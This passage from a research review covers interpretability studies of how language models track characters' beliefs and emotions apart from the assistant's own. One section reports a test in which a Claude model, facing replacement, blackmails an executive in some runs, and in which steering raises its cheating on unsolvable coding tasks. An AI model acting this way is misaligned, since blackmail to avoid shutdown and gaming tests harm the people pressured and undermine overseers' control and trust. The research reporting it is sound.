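3. When the question names Carla and the cup, it brings their tags to the last token. Attention matches them to the copies at "coffee" and retrieves the tag "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
4. The model uses "second drink" as a new pointer, looks back at the same token and retrieves the word "coffee". This is the answer lookback.

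If the question is instead what Bob believes the cup contains, the pointer combines "first character" with "second container". Neither drink has that address, so the answer is "unknown".

Prakash and colleagues tested each step by activation patching on 80 pairs of stories. In one experiment, the second story mentions Carla first and has her fill the cup with tea. The table shows what their account predicts when the original answer is "coffee", and where in Llama-3-70B-Instruct's 80 layers the predictions held.

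| Change to the activations | Predicted answer | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the last token from the second story, before the answer lookback | Beer | 34–52 |
| Copy the last token from the second story, after the answer lookback | Tea | after 56 |
| Exchange the tags stored at "beer" and "coffee" | Beer | 33–38 |
| Exchange the tags at the names and containers, with the drinks held fixed | Beer | 20–34 |

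After layer 56, the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 pairs. The answer for layers 34 to 52, "beer", is more surprising because it is wrong for both stories. The copied activation must have contained the tag "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. For the check in the last row, the researchers did not hold the drinks fixed. The answer mostly stayed "coffee", as their account predicts, because the pointer and the address changed together and still matched.

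The model uses a third lookback when one character can watch another. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Bob should know that the cup contains coffee. At the sentence that states this relation, the model creates a tag for it called a visibility ID. It keeps one copy there and sends another to the tokens that follow. When the model processes the question, the visibility lookback matches the two copies and retrieves information about Carla, probably her order tag. The model can then add what she knows to what Bob knows.

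To test this, the researchers started with a story in which Bob could not see Carla and copied in activations from a story in which he could. Replacing only the activations at the visibility sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink in layers 10 to 23. Replacing only those at the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Neither replacement worked alone in the layers between, where each would leave a pointer without a matching address. Replacing both together worked from layer 10 onwards.

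CausalToM's stories contain no false beliefs, the hardest part of the vase example. Each container holds one thing, and a character either knows what it is or doesn't, so if Carla believes her cup contains coffee, it does. Prakash and colleagues also tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, an existing dataset that does include false beliefs, and found signs of the same lookbacks in similar layers. But the tags occupied different directions in the activations, and the researchers couldn't repeat every experiment because BigToM's stories were too irregular.

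### The protagonist and the observer

An earlier paper, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024), looked for false beliefs directly. It used BigToM stories with two chat models of about 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" followed each story. The researchers gave each statement two labels, one for whether the protagonist believes it and one for whether an all-knowing observer, which they call the oracle, would.

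They trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head, one of the units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer. Probes could detect the observer's belief from many of Mistral's heads, and the best was right 97.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. Probes on most heads detected nothing about Noor's belief, but the best, in a middle layer, was right 78.3% of the time. Some heads encoded both beliefs at once, and probes on these heads reached up to 79.0% accuracy on a four-way choice where chance is 25%.

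Mistral's answers leaned the same way. It answered correctly for about 95% of the protagonists who saw the change but only 33% of those who missed it. Zhu and colleagues then steered the 16 most informative attention heads along the directions their probes had found. The last column below shows how many stories Mistral got right in both versions.

| Steering | Saw the change | Missed the change | Both right |
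|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the protagonist believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "the observer believes it" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "the protagonist believes it and the observer doesn't" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Weakening the observer's belief helped more than strengthening the protagonist's, which suggests that the facts of the story had been overriding Noor's belief. Steering along the direction that separates the two beliefs helped most, and it also raised Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs in ToMi, a dataset with a very different style, from 63.8% to 71.0%. In DeepSeek, the same kind of steering raised accuracy for protagonists who missed the change from 47% to 74%, but lowered it from 73% to 63% for those who saw it. The share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. So the steering seems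 mainly to have made DeepSeek more likely to attribute a false belief to a character, whether or not the character had one. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) describes similar probes for the protagonist and the observer in models that process video.

Zhu and colleagues treat the observer's belief as the model's own, hence the "self" in their title. A later survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), also interprets the result as a distinction between self and other. Mistral's answers give this interpretation some support. The model had processed the whole story, so it had the observer's information, and when it was wrong about a protagonist's belief, it usually gave the observer's answer.

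However, the observer label only records whether a statement is true in the story. The probe can't distinguish the views of the narrator, a careful reader and the model itself, if it has a view, because all of them would be that Noor's pitcher contains almond milk. Their views would differ for a story set in a world where Paris is the capital of Italy, because the model would have to treat that claim as true in the story and false in reality. *Mechanist* (2026), which presents an AI system for research on model internals, describes attention heads in the Pythia and OLMo models that help select between world knowledge learned in pretraining and a conflicting belief that the text assigns to someone. That makes it risky to equate "true in this text" with "what the model holds to be true". The label is even further from measuring what the assistant believes, because the assistant doesn't appear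 in the BigToM stories.

### Choosing between a belief and a fact

When a text contains both a belief and a conflicting fact, the model has to give the one that answers the question. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. They found that one part of the computation, the value slot, holds the colour, and that at the end of the question another part, the router, selects between the belief and the fact.

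To locate the slot, the researchers searched for a few directions in the activations that, when copied from another text, switched the model's answer to the colour in that text. Directions found using questions about Anna's belief had 87% to 95% of their full effect on questions about the real colour. The slot therefore holds a colour in much the same way whether it is the real colour or only what someone believes.

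To locate the router, researchers copied directions from a text about a different object in a third colour. In every case, the model's answer switched between Anna's colour and the real one. If the directions carried a colour, the model would have answered with the third colour. Removing the belief router's directions from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

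On this account, Anna's false belief stays separate from the facts because the model selects the right value when it needs one. If it selected the wrong value, it would treat her belief as fact even if it had stored both correctly. When the text continued with just "The cup is", without mentioning Anna or reality, the models defaulted to the real colour at least 75% of the time.

A model may use the same arrangement to separate what is true in Mara's story from what is true outside it. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) compared beliefs with paintings, films, dreams, memories and hypothetical situations in three models with about 3 billion parameters. Directions that selected the value for one kind of context also worked for the others, with transfer scores between 0.71 and 0.89 on a scale where 1 is full control. However, the tests mainly concerned the colours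 of objects, not anyone's character.

A model can retrieve a character's outdated belief without a mechanism specific to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compared a character who misses a change, a photograph taken before a change, and a copy of a Python list made before a program alters the original. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a group of attention heads in the middle layers responded whenever the belief, photograph or copy no longer matched the current state. Later heads then retrieved the answer. Across heads, effects in the belief task correlated at 0.90 with effects in the code task and at 0.76 with effects in the photograph task.

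The researchers then steered 22 of the middle-layer heads. A direction taken from photographs shifted the model's answers about beliefs by 23.2 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), compared with 20.9 for a direction taken from beliefs. Sahin and colleagues suggest that this signal selects the old value or the current one, and that a lookback then fetches it.

A signal that a belief is out of date does not identify whose belief it is, which is the important limit for binding. For each story, they asked about one believer and offered two possible answers, and they left comparing Alice's belief with Bob's to future work. The tags in CausalToM identify the believer, but its stories contain no false beliefs. A fuller test would give two characters different false beliefs about the same vase and then swap the characters' tags.

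### How reliably models attribute beliefs

Models have had more trouble with a user's false beliefs than with a character's. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) asked models to confirm beliefs stated outright in the text. In the first-person version, the user states a belief and asks whether they hold it. In the third-person version, the belief belongs to a named person, such as Mary. When the belief was false, the models were right 80.7% of the time in the third person and 54.4% in the first.

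The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o's accuracy on first-person beliefs fell from 98.2% when the belief was true to 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. For third-person beliefs, a false belief lowered accuracy by only 1.6% in GPT-4o and later models, compared with 15.5% in older ones, according to Nature Asia's press release (2025).

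Suzgun and colleagues found that these models often corrected the user's facts and did not acknowledge the belief. The models are very unlikely to have lost track of a belief the user had just stated, so the gap between first and third person probably reflects how the assistant treats users more than how well the model records beliefs. Developers train assistants to correct false claims, and the assistant can correct a user who states a false belief but not Mary, who isn't in the conversation.

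Models have failed on harder third-person stories too. Sclar and colleagues (2025) generated stories in which characters enter, leave, talk and move objects in varying combinations, then searched for the ones that models get wrong. Sahin and colleagues report that accuracy on these stories fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Because the search selected for difficulty, these figures don't measure accuracy on ordinary stories. But a modest extension to a story can also cause failures. When Prakash and colleagues added a third character, container and drink to CausalToM, their three models still coped if no character could see another, but none was consistently correct once the story specified who could see whom.

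Newer models track beliefs in short stories much more consistently. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, including GPT-5 and Claude. They wrote new variations on the standard tasks so that the models could not have seen them in training. Reasoning models were more robust to changes in wording or details. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to a more dependable search for the right answer rather than to a new way of reasoning about minds.

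An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested language models for the curse of knowledge, the tendency for what we know to bias our judgement of what someone else believes. The models had to estimate how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 gave about 100% to the container where the character believed the object was and 0% to the one that actually held it. GPT-4o gave the container matching the character's belief only 43% in one version of the story and about 77% in others. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so today's leading models are unlikely to fail basic false-belief stories. A novel with dozens of characters, each with their own partial knowledge, would be a harder test.

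### From a character's belief to the assistant's conduct

For short stories, the evidence supports the first condition, that the model records who each trait belongs to. Changing a character's tag changes the model's answer about what that character believes. But these beliefs are narrow. Recording that Noor is wrong about one pitcher of milk is different from recording that she is gullible or distrusts everyone she works with. The model would have to infer a lasting trait from many such episodes, and none of these experiments followed a character long enough to test that.

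Like the experiments on cities and boxes, these experiments are little evidence of what the assistant does. Steele and colleagues' questions about reality come closest to testing this, because a model has to set Anna's belief aside to answer them. In the main comparison, the models gave the real colour 97% to 100% of the time, but they were base models completing a sentence, with no assistant and no user. In a more direct test, a character in a story would believe that a dangerous medicine is safe, and the user would then ask whether to take it.

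Tracking beliefs accurately can also help a deceiver. Mara can sell glass as crystal only because she keeps track of what her customer believes. Prakash and colleagues mention deception and persuasion as possible misuses of this ability.

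## Is the assistant represented differently from other speakers?

The experiments on cities, boxes and beliefs didn't include the assistant, so they can't test the second of the four conditions, that a model can tell the assistant apart from other owners of traits. The results of two 2026 papers seem to conflict on this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the assistant's emotions along the same directions as other speakers' emotions. In two smaller open models, some features are active in most of the assistant's replies but in almost none of the stories the models write.

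### Emotion at the current token

The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues extracted from stories follow whichever emotion matters at the current token. To find out whose emotion that is in a chat, the researchers wrote eight user messages whose emotion differs from the one expected in the reply. In one, a user cheerfully reports putting a whole retirement fund into a new cryptocurrency. The vectors' activity at the end of the user's message was almost unrelated to their activity at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply (r = 0.11). Activity at the colon predicted the reply's emotion better (r = 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). The same vectors therefore reflect the user's emotion while the model reads the user's message, and the assistant's once the model is about to reply.

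The model can also retrieve the emotion of a person mentioned earlier in a text. In 16 short texts, one person felt one emotion, a second person felt another, and a later sentence referred to both. When a text referred back to a calm friend as "her", the "calm" vector was weak in the early layers and grew stronger in the later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed weak. So the model had kept track of who felt what. It may do this with something like a binding ID, but this experiment doesn't show how it works.

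Sofroniew and colleagues then looked for a direction that would show a speaker's emotion at every token, even when the emotion had no bearing on the words. They generated dialogues in which a character's emotion was open, hidden or irrelevant to the conversation, and trained a classifier to pick the right emotion out of 15. In some dialogues, a character who felt one emotion wrote a story about people who showed another, much as the assistant might write about Mara. The classifier was right 76% of the time on these, compared with 7% by chance. However, it hardly responded to ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. It had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. If the model does keep a lasting emotional state for each character, the researchers think the state is either nonlinear, which would hide it from this kind of probe, or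 stored at earlier tokens and retrieved through attention.

The researchers also searched for concealed emotions, with a similar result. They generated conversations in which a character felt one emotion but displayed another, and extracted vectors for the hidden emotion. The "anger" vector was active when people with good reason to be angry said they weren't. Strengthening such vectors made characters deny the emotion but had little effect on how often the assistant used blackmail in a test of misconduct. The vectors seem to represent deflecting an emotion rather than one character's hidden feeling.

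### Present speaker and other speaker

These results leave open whether the model represents the assistant's emotions differently from other speakers' emotions. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with a randomly assigned emotion for each speaker. For example, an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. They then extracted four vectors for each of the 171 emotions, one for each combination of whose turn it was and whose emotion they were measuring.

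| | The human's emotion | The assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Measured in the human's turn | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Measured in the assistant's turn | Other speaker | Present speaker |

If the model had a direction for "the assistant is angry", the two vectors in the right-hand column would be similar, because both concern the assistant's anger. Instead, the similar vectors were on the diagonals. Write v(t, o) for the vector of some emotion measured in the turn of t and owned by o, with H for the human and A for the assistant. The result was

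v(A, A) ≈ v(H, H)

v(A, H) ≈ v(H, A)

v(A, A) · v(A, H) ≈ 0

According to the last line, the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors are nearly perpendicular. So the model distinguishes "whoever is speaking now is angry" from "the other speaker is angry", and it uses the same two directions whichever speaker is the assistant.

The pattern did not depend on the names "Human" and "Assistant". Changing them to "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced much the same vectors, both for bare transcripts and for dialogues that the assistant told as a story at a user's request. The original vectors, from stories about invented people, were also closer to the present-speaker vectors than to the other-speaker ones.

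When Mara shouts at a customer in a story, she is the present speaker, even though her words are part of the assistant's reply. Her anger should then activate roughly the same direction as the assistant's own anger would. In a similar case from one of the transcripts, a user asked for a monologue by a fictional AI that develops its own goals, and the "guilt" vector was active throughout. One can't tell from the vector alone whether the guilt belongs to the character or reflects how the model assesses the character's plans. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using such vectors to monitor models for desperation or anger, which would also require working out whose emotion had been detected.

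The other-speaker vectors represent the other person's emotion and also how the present speaker reacts to it. The researchers added these vectors to the model's activations while it answered the greeting "Hi, Claude." The vector for a frightened other speaker made the assistant tell the user they were safe, and the vector for an angry one made it apologise. The present-speaker vector for fear made the assistant sound frightened. Similarities between the vectors fit this pattern, since the vector for another speaker's anger most resembles the present speaker's vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". Several of the steered replies were incoherent, though, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

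Most of this machinery seems to come from pretraining. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) found a similar arrangement of emotions in a model without post-training. The main axis again ran from unpleasant to pleasant, and its correlation with human ratings was 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reported correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. These figures describe how emotions relate to one another, not how a model records whose emotions they are.

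Post-training gives the assistant a temperament. Just before a reply, vectors such as "brooding" and "reflective" were more active in Claude Sonnet 4.5 than in its base model, while "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" were less active. A lasting trait of the assistant could therefore be a tendency for certain vectors, shared with other speakers, to become active when it speaks, without any direction reserved for the assistant.

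Because the directions are shared, vectors taken from stories about characters can change how often the assistant misbehaves, as well as its preferences. In one test, an assistant at a company learned that it was about to be wiped and replaced, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the same amount of the "calm" vector lowered it to 0%. On seven programming tasks that had no honest solution, the model cheated about 5% of the time when "desperate" was strongly suppressed and about 70% of the time when it was strongly boosted, sometimes with no sign of desperation in the text. The researchers added the vectors by hand in these experiments. They did not test for a leak from Mara, which would mean having the assistant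 write about a desperate character and then checking whether it became more likely to cheat.

### Assistant features in role-play and stories

*Many Are My Names* looks for the assistant in a different way, by asking which features set one kind of speaker apart from another. Its main subject is Gemma-3-4B-IT, a chat model from Google with 4 billion parameters, and it repeats the central tests on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers collected 42,500 short replies in three settings:

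- As the assistant, the model answered everyday messages in which the user expressed one of 25 emotions.
- In role-play, it answered mostly the same messages as Jamy, a janitor in a CD shop, Jane, an English teacher, a factory robot, or a dog called Poppy.
- In the story setting, it wrote a story in which a character expressed one of the emotions.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to decompose the activations at an early, a middle and a late layer. They looked at the tokens between the user's turn and the model's (the boundary tokens), and at the words "you" and "I". Tens of thousands of features were active there. They kept only features that were active in at least 40% of samples at one of the boundary tokens, or 60% for the pronouns. They also dropped features that were about equally active in every setting, and boundary features that depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

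Finally, they steered each remaining feature up and down on 12 test prompts, at twice its peak activation, and had another language model describe what changed. That model's judgments of individual outputs matched a human annotator's 92% of the time. They kept only features with a consistent effect, which left 529 across the three layers. Of these, 15 made the output more like the assistant. Some added the assistant's habits, such as offering help, and some added its identity as an AI. Others replaced the character with an assistant who commented on how to play the part. None of 150 random directions reliably had any of these effects.

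The assistant shared 98 of the features with the personas but only 12 with the stories. Features for the assistant's habits were active in 82% of samples on average when the model spoke as the assistant, 57% when it played a persona, and close to none when it wrote a story. For some of the individual features, the table gives the percentage of samples in which each was active.

| Effect of strengthening the feature | Assistant | Janitor | Teacher | Robot | Dog | Story |
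|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforts the user | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Asks if there are any questions | 85.1 | 89.9 | 100 | 61.0 | 8.9 | 0 |
| Says it is here to help and chat | 85.4 | 8.4 | 28.5 | 69.3 | 14.2 | 0.1 |
| Describes itself as an AI | 94.9 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 98.9 | 47.0 | 21.1 |
| Describes itself as Google's Gemma | 86.2 | 11.0 | 22.2 | 67.7 | 28.4 | 0 |

A persona keeps some of the assistant's features and loses others. The dog comforts the user as reliably as the assistant does but seldom asks if there are any questions. The teacher is closest to the assistant in tone and subject matter, and the robot is closest in its identity as a machine. The assistant and all four personas share 24 features at the early layer but only 9 at the late one. The personas' features are also more specific at the late layer, such as fidgeting for the dog and heavy machinery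 for the robot.

Llama showed the same pattern. The features for the assistant's habits and identity were active in 74% of assistant samples, 56% of role-play samples and at most 0.1% of story samples.

The near-zero figures for stories are weaker evidence than they appear that the model separates the assistant from a character it narrates, because the settings differ in more than the speaker. In the assistant and role-play settings, a user says that they are stressed or sad, and someone answers them. In the story setting, the user only asks for a story, so nothing would activate a feature for comforting the user, whoever the model represents as speaking. A fairer comparison would have a distressed user ask for a story, or have one character comfort another.

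The steering results are stronger evidence of a difference. In Gemma, strengthening five of the six features for the assistant's habits changed the assistant and the personas but not the characters in stories. The identity features in earlier layers didn't affect story characters either, but the two in later layers did. In Llama, none of the habit or identity features affected the characters. When steering had any effect on a story, the assistant appeared alongside the story as a separate speaker or addressed the user while writing.

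### Immersive simulation mode

Suppressing certain features for vivid, literary writing in Gemma made the prose plainer and, unexpectedly, brought back the assistant, either as a commentator or through its mannerisms. Two features at the early layer stood out, and the researchers regard them as parts of an "immersive simulation mode". The model writes as the character when this mode is on, and as an assistant attempting a story or a role when it is off, often opening with "here's a short story".

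The launch gate is active on only 1% to 3% of tokens, mostly where a role or a story begins. The other feature, the speech carrier, stays active through stretches of a character's speech. Llama has a single feature that works like a gate. The next table shows the percentage of samples in which each feature was active at least once. In the last column, the model continued a story opening without being asked to write a story.

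| Feature | Assistant | Janitor | Teacher | Robot | Dog | Requested story | Continued story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, launch gate | 7.7 | 100 | 98.3 | 90.8 | 96.7 | 100 | 20.5 |
| Gemma, speech carrier | 4.3 | 100 | 45.0 | 97.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama, gate | 0 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 85.8 |

The teacher's 45% shows that the model can play a part without the speech carrier, probably because an English teacher talks much like the assistant. So the mode seems to depend both on whether the model has been given a role and on how much the character's manner differs from the assistant's.

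The speech carrier also appears in ordinary replies, with no role or story in the prompt. It was active in 23% of replies to one group of messages expressing stress and 16% of replies to one expressing anger. It was rarer when the emotion concerned a third person than when it concerned the user or the assistant. It was active in about 6% of replies to playful messages. When a user called the assistant a "wise digital oracle" and asked it to settle a quarrel over a shared drive, the reply opened with the stage direction "(Adjusts digital spectacles, emits a low hum of processing)". In a milder case, the assistant invited a user overwhelmed by the choice of yoga mats to take a deep breath "with me", which implies that it can breathe. Suppressing the speech carrier removed both the stage directions and the suggestions of a body.

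In a small test with 12 emotional and 12 neutral ten-turn conversations, Gemma entered the mode at its first reply to the emotional messages and stayed there. Llama started from zero and reached the level of its role-play personas by the fourth turn. Neither model did so in the neutral conversations. *Many Are My Names* links this to drift along the Assistant Axis, a direction other researchers have used to measure how far a model has moved from its usual persona. But a high reading doesn't always mean strange behaviour, since Llama kept repeating safety refusals in three of the emotional conversations while the feature was active.

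These lapses show that the prompt's instructions don't determine the boundary between detached and in-character writing. The assistant took on a theatrical manner, which the user's wording had often invited. There was no other character in these conversations, so the lapses don't show a trait passing from a character to the assistant.

### A mark on the assistant's messages

A chat model also needs to know which messages in a conversation are its own. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested this by placing the same text in an assistant message, a user message or a system message, which is where developers put their instructions. The words were identical, so any difference in the activations had to come from the role. They describe the activation h at a given layer and token, for a message in role r, as

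h(r) ≈ c + 1{r = assistant} · u + ε

where c is the content, u is a mark present only when the message is in the assistant's role, and ε is everything else. If a model has such a mark, its activations for the user and system versions should lie close together, with those for the assistant version set apart.

Of 25 open models, 13 represented the assistant differently from other speakers. Seven of those 13 could also identify their own messages, and none of the other 12 could. For example, when asked who had written a message, Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for messages from other speakers.

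To test whether the models use the mark, Li and colleagues found the eight directions per layer in which assistant and user messages differ most, then replaced an assistant message's values along those directions with those of a user message. All six models they edited stopped recognizing the message as their own. The reverse edit made the models identify user messages as their own, though the strength of this effect varied widely. The edits also changed how some models played a guessing game whose rules depended on who had written a message, even though no one asked the models who had written it.

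This is the clearest evidence that a model can represent the assistant's role separately from the assistant's words. But the mark applies to a whole message. In Qwen3.8-27B, it was as strong in the last third of a message as in the first. If the assistant writes a story in which Mara speaks, her lines would presumably carry the same mark as the rest of the message. So the mark could help a model distinguish a user's claims from its own, but it would not separate the assistant from a character it is writing.

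### How the findings fit together

The results on emotion and on assistant features are compatible if a model stores emotions relative to the speaker but also represents who the speaker is. In symbols, the activation at a token might be roughly

h ≈ c + i(s) + g(e₁) + g′(e₂)

where c is again the content, i(s) represents the identity and manner of the speaker s, e₁ is the present speaker's emotion and e₂ the other speaker's. The functions g and g′ are the same for everyone. When Mara is hostile and when the assistant is hostile, the activations then share g(hostile) and differ in i(s). This also explains why steering works on the assistant with vectors from stories, since adding g(hostile) has much the same meaning whatever i(s) is.

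Each method was likely to miss what the other found. An emotion vector captures what distinguishes one emotion from another, so a component that is always present when the assistant speaks cancels out. Sofroniew and colleagues say that they may have missed representations specific to the assistant. The filter in *Many Are My Names* discards any feature that is about equally active in all settings, so a hostility feature shared by the assistant, the personas and the story characters would be among the first it removed. The small overlap between the assistant and the stories was measured only among features selected for telling speakers apart, so it is weak evidence of how many features they share overall.

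The models also differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a leading model when Anthropic studied it, while the Gemma and Llama models have 4 and 8 billion parameters and are much older than today's best models. Li and colleagues found that size was a poor predictor of whether a model had the mark. Two models with 9 billion parameters had it at every layer, and five with 27 to 36 billion lacked it. Model family and training may matter more, so other chat models may not have the shared emotion directions found in Claude or the assistant features found in Gemma.

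The data also differed. In the dialogues written for Claude, either speaker could have any emotion, so the assistant could be furious or in despair. Real assistants rarely speak that way, and a direction specific to the assistant's usual feelings might not show up in such text. Gemma and Llama wrote their own replies, but these were only 50 tokens long. Running the two-by-two design on Gemma, with Mara in the assistant's place for half of the dialogues, would test both parts of the account in one model.

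The evidence about emotions also may not apply to traits such as dishonesty, which last longer. The features for secrecy and sycophancy that Marks and colleagues describe suggest that models also use the same trait concepts for characters and the assistant. But it is not known whether a model stores dishonesty relative to the present speaker, as Claude does with anger.

### Narrating Mara and playing her

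When a model narrates Mara, the second condition holds fairly well for identity and manner. In Gemma and Llama, the assistant's habits are nearly absent from the story, the immersive mode is on, and steering most of the assistant's features leaves the characters unchanged. The condition holds only in a weaker sense for emotion. Claude has no separate direction for Mara's anger, so it has to track when she stops speaking and the assistant resumes. It tracks the switch from the user's turn to the assistant's well, as the activity at the colon shows. The switch from a character's last line back to the assistant's voice has no such marker, and the character's emotion may be most likely to leak there. One could test for a leak by measuring the "hostile" vector and the speech carrier at the end of a story about a cruel trader and again at the start of the answer about France.

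When a model plays Mara, her separation from the assistant is a matter of degree. The features for the assistant's habits stay active more than half of the time, and the feature for being an AI is active in 47% to 99% of samples. The immersive mode distinguishes most personas from the assistant, but it distinguishes a persona who sounds like the assistant much less. Mara's words would also appear in a message marked as the assistant's, and her anger would be represented along the present-speaker direction. The model therefore likely represents "Mara lies" and "the assistant lies" more similarly when it speaks as her than when it writes about her.

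That closeness could lead a persona to keep the assistant's habit of comforting people and be gentler than its role requires, which would make a cruel character safer to play. The same closeness could also make it easier for the character's cruelty to carry over into the assistant's later replies. *Many Are My Names* used only a janitor, a teacher, a robot and a dog as personas, so it did not test either possibility with a cruel or dishonest character.

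## Does a model that plays a character adopt the character's beliefs?

If a user asks a model to speak as Charles Darwin in 1882, it may say that light travels through the aether, a medium that physicists later decided does not exist. The model may be saying what Darwin would have said while still representing the claim as false. Or the role may change what the model represents as true, and the error could then carry over into the assistant's own answers. Beliefs like this one are easier to study than cruelty or kindness because researchers can check them against the facts.

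The results of two 2026 papers seem to conflict. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that asking a model to play a historical figure barely changes which claims it represents as true. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's representations of what is true can reverse within a few turns. Both papers used truth probes, so their results depend on what those probes measure.

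### Truth probes

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple statements that were clearly true or clearly false, such as which country a city is in. To find where a model stores its verdict on a statement, they ran LLaMA-2-13B on "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and copied in activations from a run with "Toronto", which makes the statement true. Copying them at the end of the sentence pushed the model's verdict towards "true", so the probes read the activations there. The simplest probe uses the difference between two averages:

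θ = μ_true − μ_false

p(h) = σ(θ · h)

Here μ_true and μ_false are the average activations for true and false statements, h is the activation for a new statement (with the overall average subtracted), and σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. A high score means h is more similar to the activations for true training statements than to those for false ones. The training labels record whether each statement is true, not whether the model believes it, so the probe may pick up any other difference between the two sets.

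A probe that seems to detect truth might instead detect plausibility, since true statements tend to be more predictable text. Marks and Tegmark used negated statements to separate the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives France a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false. Across such statements, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63. Probes trained to tell likely sentence endings from unlikely ones did worse than chance on this kind of data, while truth probes trained on statements and their negations generalised better. The truth direction, θ, also affected the model's answers. Adding it to the activations of false statements about Spanish words moved LLaMA-2-13B's verdict 85% of the way to the one it gives for true statements.

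However, Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, so they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". This matters for the Darwin example because belief in the aether was common in 1882, and old texts assert it as fact. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that the sentences before a statement change its truth score, often even when they are irrelevant. They also discuss the objection that a probe may detect what a person mentioned in the text would believe. Such a probe would confuse the character's beliefs with the model's own, which binding is supposed to keep separate.

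A model might learn a truth direction simply because it helps to predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, examined news articles and found that false statements cluster. Two statements from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were scattered at random. A model that works out whether a text is reliable can therefore predict the rest of it better. The researchers trained a tiny transformer on pairs of facts that were both correct with probability ρ and otherwise both random. Knowing which kind of pair it was dealing with could save the model up to

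H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicted the second fact, and it did learn a direction that separated true pairs from false ones. If large models learn their truth directions in the same way, a truth score is partly a judgement about the text or its speaker. A role could then shift the score without changing any fact stored in the weights.

### Fifteen historical personas

Sturgeon and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the main tests on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. Their 15 personas were ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they had another model write 120 accepted falsehoods, which the persona would have believed, and 120 rejected falsehoods on similar topics, which the persona would have known to be wrong. For Darwin, "The luminiferous aether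 transmits light waves" is an accepted falsehood, and "Sound travels faster than light" would be a rejected one. Both claims are false, so a change that affects only the aether claim must have something to do with Darwin's views or his period.

They gave the model each persona in four ways:

- In prompting, a system message describes the persona's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
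- With examples in context, up to 32 questions and answers about the persona's life come before the test, without naming the persona.
- In finetuning, the model trains on 300 answers in the persona's voice.
- In character training, the researchers write a short "constitution" describing the persona's voice and worldview. They train the model to prefer answers that fit it over its own ordinary answers, and then train it on the persona's descriptions of itself.

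With the first and third methods, at least 98% of the model's answers to questions about its identity were in character. With 32 examples in context, only 50% were, because the model adopted the identities of famous people far more readily than those of obscure ones. For comparison, the researchers tested models with emergent misalignment caused by finetuning on bad medical advice.

Three tests measured how far a model had adopted a belief. Applied to Darwin and the aether, they work like this:

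1. For the probe score, the researchers put the claim in a user message and read the activation at its last token. They rescale the scores so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The lift is how far the claim's score rises when the model takes on the persona.
2. For the challenge, they write the claim into the model's own reply, in words that Darwin might use. The user answers, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model then judges whether the next reply defends the claim.
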